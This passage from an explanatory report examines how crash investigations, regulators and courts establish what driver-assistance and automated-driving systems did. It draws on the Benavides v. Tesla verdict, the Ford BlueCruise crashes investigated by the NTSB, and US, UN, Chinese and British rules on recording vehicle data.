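| The network detected her but forecast that she would wait | Weakens it, but may support a claim about the forecaster |
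| The network forecast her path correctly, but the planner ignored it | Weakens it, but may support a claim about the planner |

A log of boxes and forecasts might be enough to tell these apart. The family would need to look inside the network only if the outputs were missing or it was unclear whether the planner used them.

An internal reason could also show what the company knew. If a company sold a car after its engineers found that the planner ignored the rear camera, as Motzkus and Bernhard found with the iPad planner, that finding could support a claim for punitive damages, which punish a company instead of compensating a victim. The evidence of fault would be the engineers' report and what the managers did about it.

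### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known US trial over driver-assistance software shows how much a court can decide without knowing the network's reason, and how much trouble missing records can cause. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he bent down to look for the phone he had dropped, and the car went through a junction at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

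Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had allowed drivers to use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had not properly warned them about its limits. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports damages of $19.5 million for Benavides' estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

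Neither side's main argument depended on what Autopilot's network had responded to, but the two sides did dispute Tesla's handling of the crash data. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash, which an expert working for them recovered from the car's computer. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

The recovered data gave the jury a record of the crash that did not depend on McGee's memory. The dispute over the data also gave the plaintiffs a reason to question Tesla's word. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that trust in the company came up several times, including in closing arguments, though its example is the name "Autopilot", which the plaintiffs' lawyer called misleading, rather than the missing data. Nobody can tell from the verdict how much the missing data influenced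 the jury. But if the expert had not recovered the data, the jury would have had less evidence, and Tesla, which controlled the data, would have benefited.

Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending as of its latest entry, in July. The Chamber, a business lobby, has asked the appeals court to reject what it calls a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". If the court agrees, claimants may find it harder to rely on an alternative design that few carmakers use. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the verdict or order a new trial. If Tesla remains liable, they want the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M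 Autopilot crash verdict*.

### What cars have to record

A company can only hand over a record that exists. The main rules on what cars record and what companies report are as follows:

| Rule | What it covers | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US event data recorders (49 CFR Part 563) | Speed, braking, throttle and similar data | In force, with longer recordings from 2028 |
| US crash reporting order | A form about each reportable crash | In force, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation |
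| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Safety and data storage for automated driving | Adopted in June 2026 |
| China's GB 44497-2024 | Recorders for automated driving | In force since January 2026 |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Approval, liability and investigation | Passed, with full implementation planned for late 2027 |

The US recorder rule applies only to cars that have a recorder, though nearly all new ones do. It now requires five seconds of data before a crash, at two readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) will raise this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. Carmakers must meet the new requirement in a quarter of their recorder-equipped cars from September 2028 and, with exceptions for small manufacturers and some others, in all of them from September 2031.

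NHTSA wanted the longer recordings because five seconds captured less than 1% of what happens as a car goes through a junction. The agency estimated the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per car, but it delayed the change after the industry warned that some carmakers might otherwise switch their recorders off.

The longer recordings will still contain nothing about automated driving. An engineering group asked NHTSA to require a separate recorder that would show whether a person or the system was driving. NHTSA declined because the request went beyond the rule it was amending. It said it would have to begin separate rulemaking if the United States voted for a global regulation on such recorders.

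The crash reporting order covers both driver assistance and fully automated driving. A company must report a crash within five days if the system was on in the 30 seconds before the crash and somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For fully automated cars, the five-day rule also covers crashes that lead to a tow, and companies report many minor crashes monthly. The form includes the car's movement before the crash and a short narrative.

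In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and rejects calls to add near misses, because reporting them would increase the burden on companies. Companies therefore don't have to report a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA has to learn of such cases from complaints, the press or its own inquiries.

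The UN rules go further. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, they rely less on fixed tests than on a company's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring of cars on the road.

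GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes the recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving. It stores time-stamped events, such as when the system switched on, and a more detailed record around a collision, including the car's motion and information from its sensors. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed in April 2026 to require images from seven seconds before the event to seven seconds after it. An investigator could use these images to check when our pedestrian came into view.

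The European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain also proposed wording on "detected objects" in February. Japan and the Commission made proposals for a second phase of data requirements. A list of detected objects would help show whether the car had recognised her, but it would contain no tracks or forecasts.

China's standard sets its own requirements for storing and retrieving data and for recorders that survive a crash. It is less clear how much of a car's perception the standard covers. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative said that a related national regulation on automated driving would follow the UN draft with more detailed provisions.

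Britain's Act comes closest to writing the conduct test into law. It requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents in order to reduce future risk rather than assign blame. The Act leaves the contents of the record to later rules. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains how a recorder could show that the system was driving, in which case the company responsible for the system would be liable instead of the person on board.

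Neither US rule requires tracks, forecasts or internal features. The descriptions of the UN recorder mention sensor information and images, but no forecasts or internal features. So even if a car met all these requirements, investigators might not be able to tell what it had predicted our pedestrian would do.

### Two fatal Ford BlueCruise crashes

The US NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes involving Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise. This driver-assistance system steers and controls speed on some motorways while the driver watches the road. In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, one Mach-E hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia eight days later, another hit a stationary car at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone and pushed it into a second car, killing the drivers of both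 cars it struck or pushed into. Investigators found no record that either Ford or its driver braked or steered before impact.

The NTSB found that the San Antonio driver was distracted by the car's central screen and relied too much on the automation. The Philadelphia driver was impaired, speeding and probably using her phone. The agency also concluded that the Fords' collision warning and emergency braking likely could not handle stationary vehicles at night and at such speeds. It reached these findings without an account of what any network had responded to.

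Investigators could also fully explain one software failure. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road three times, for a total of one second. Each glance reset the timer for the distraction alert, even though none lasted longer than 0.4 seconds. As in Tempe, investigators could trace the problem to a rule that people had written.

The records of the driving itself were much poorer. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module saved nothing from the crash. Ford suggested the module might have lost power, but photographs and police video showed the car's hazard lights still flashing. A separate stream of data to Ford ended five and a half minutes before impact.

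In Philadelphia, the module saved only the last two seconds of data before the crash, starting when the Ford was about 65 metres from impact. Another car had just swerved around the stationary vehicles, and investigators wanted to know whether it had hidden them from the Ford until the last moment. Two seconds of data were too little to settle this, and the camera images were very low resolution.

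Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later from the NTSB. Investigators needed Ford's help to read the data, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier. The NTSB says that without Ford's help it could not even have established that BlueCruise was on.

None of this broke a federal recording rule, because no such rule exists for these systems. The NTSB recommended one in 2017. NHTSA later planned to propose additional data requirements but dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB reports that the European Union, by contrast, requires new cars to record the state of all their safety and accident-avoidance systems for 30 seconds before a crash.

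In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that US cars with such systems record at least whether each system was available and on, whether it had blocked an attempt to switch it on, and any faults or driver alerts. It also wants cars to notify their manufacturers automatically of reportable crashes. Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that Ford promised to take the recommendations seriously and pointed out that the NTSB had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise.

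Even the NTSB's minimum list of data doesn't include the objects the car detected. From the data on that list, investigators would have known that BlueCruise was on, but not whether it had missed the stationary cars or had detected and dismissed them. The difference didn't matter much for the probable cause, but it could matter a great deal to an engineer deciding what to fix.

### Who can get the data and the network

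Under US law, the data in an event data recorder belongs to the car's owner, or to the lessee if the car is leased. Others need consent, a court order or another legal exception to access it. This protects drivers, but when a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, the data may belong to the company she wants to sue.

The recorder also holds only a small part of what investigators would need for the decisive test described earlier. The US recorder rule doesn't require a company to keep the rest, such as the sensor data or the network itself. A court can order a company to hand over evidence it has, but that won't help if the company has deleted the network.

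GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a better arrangement for ordinary records under the UN rules. Stored data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, so investigators should not need a supplier's own tool. A network is harder to share because it is a trade secret and may need the company's own hardware to run. A court could instead let an independent expert run agreed tests on the company's premises, with both sides present. The company would still control the equipment, so the expert would first have to check that a rerun matched the log from the crash.

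Few cases would justify the expense. The people who look into a crash want different things from it:

| Who | What they mainly need to establish | Records they need | When they need the network's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigators | What happened and how to prevent it | Sensor data, objects, tracks, forecasts, plans, alerts and who was in control | When the outputs are wrong and no written rule explains why |
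| Regulators | Whether the cars pose an unreasonable risk | Crash reports, failures across the fleet and software versions | When there are too few failures to show a pattern, or a fix has not worked |
| Courts | Whether someone was at fault or a product was defective, and whether that caused the harm | Speed, timing, what was visible, who was in control and what the company knew | When rival explanations lead to different verdicts |
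| Developers | What to change, and whether the change works | All of the above, with the exact network and its memory | Often, because the wrong explanation can lead to the wrong fix |
| Victims and families | What happened, who is responsible and whether it could happen again | A readable account and access to the evidence behind it | When they want to know why, even if it doesn't affect compensation |
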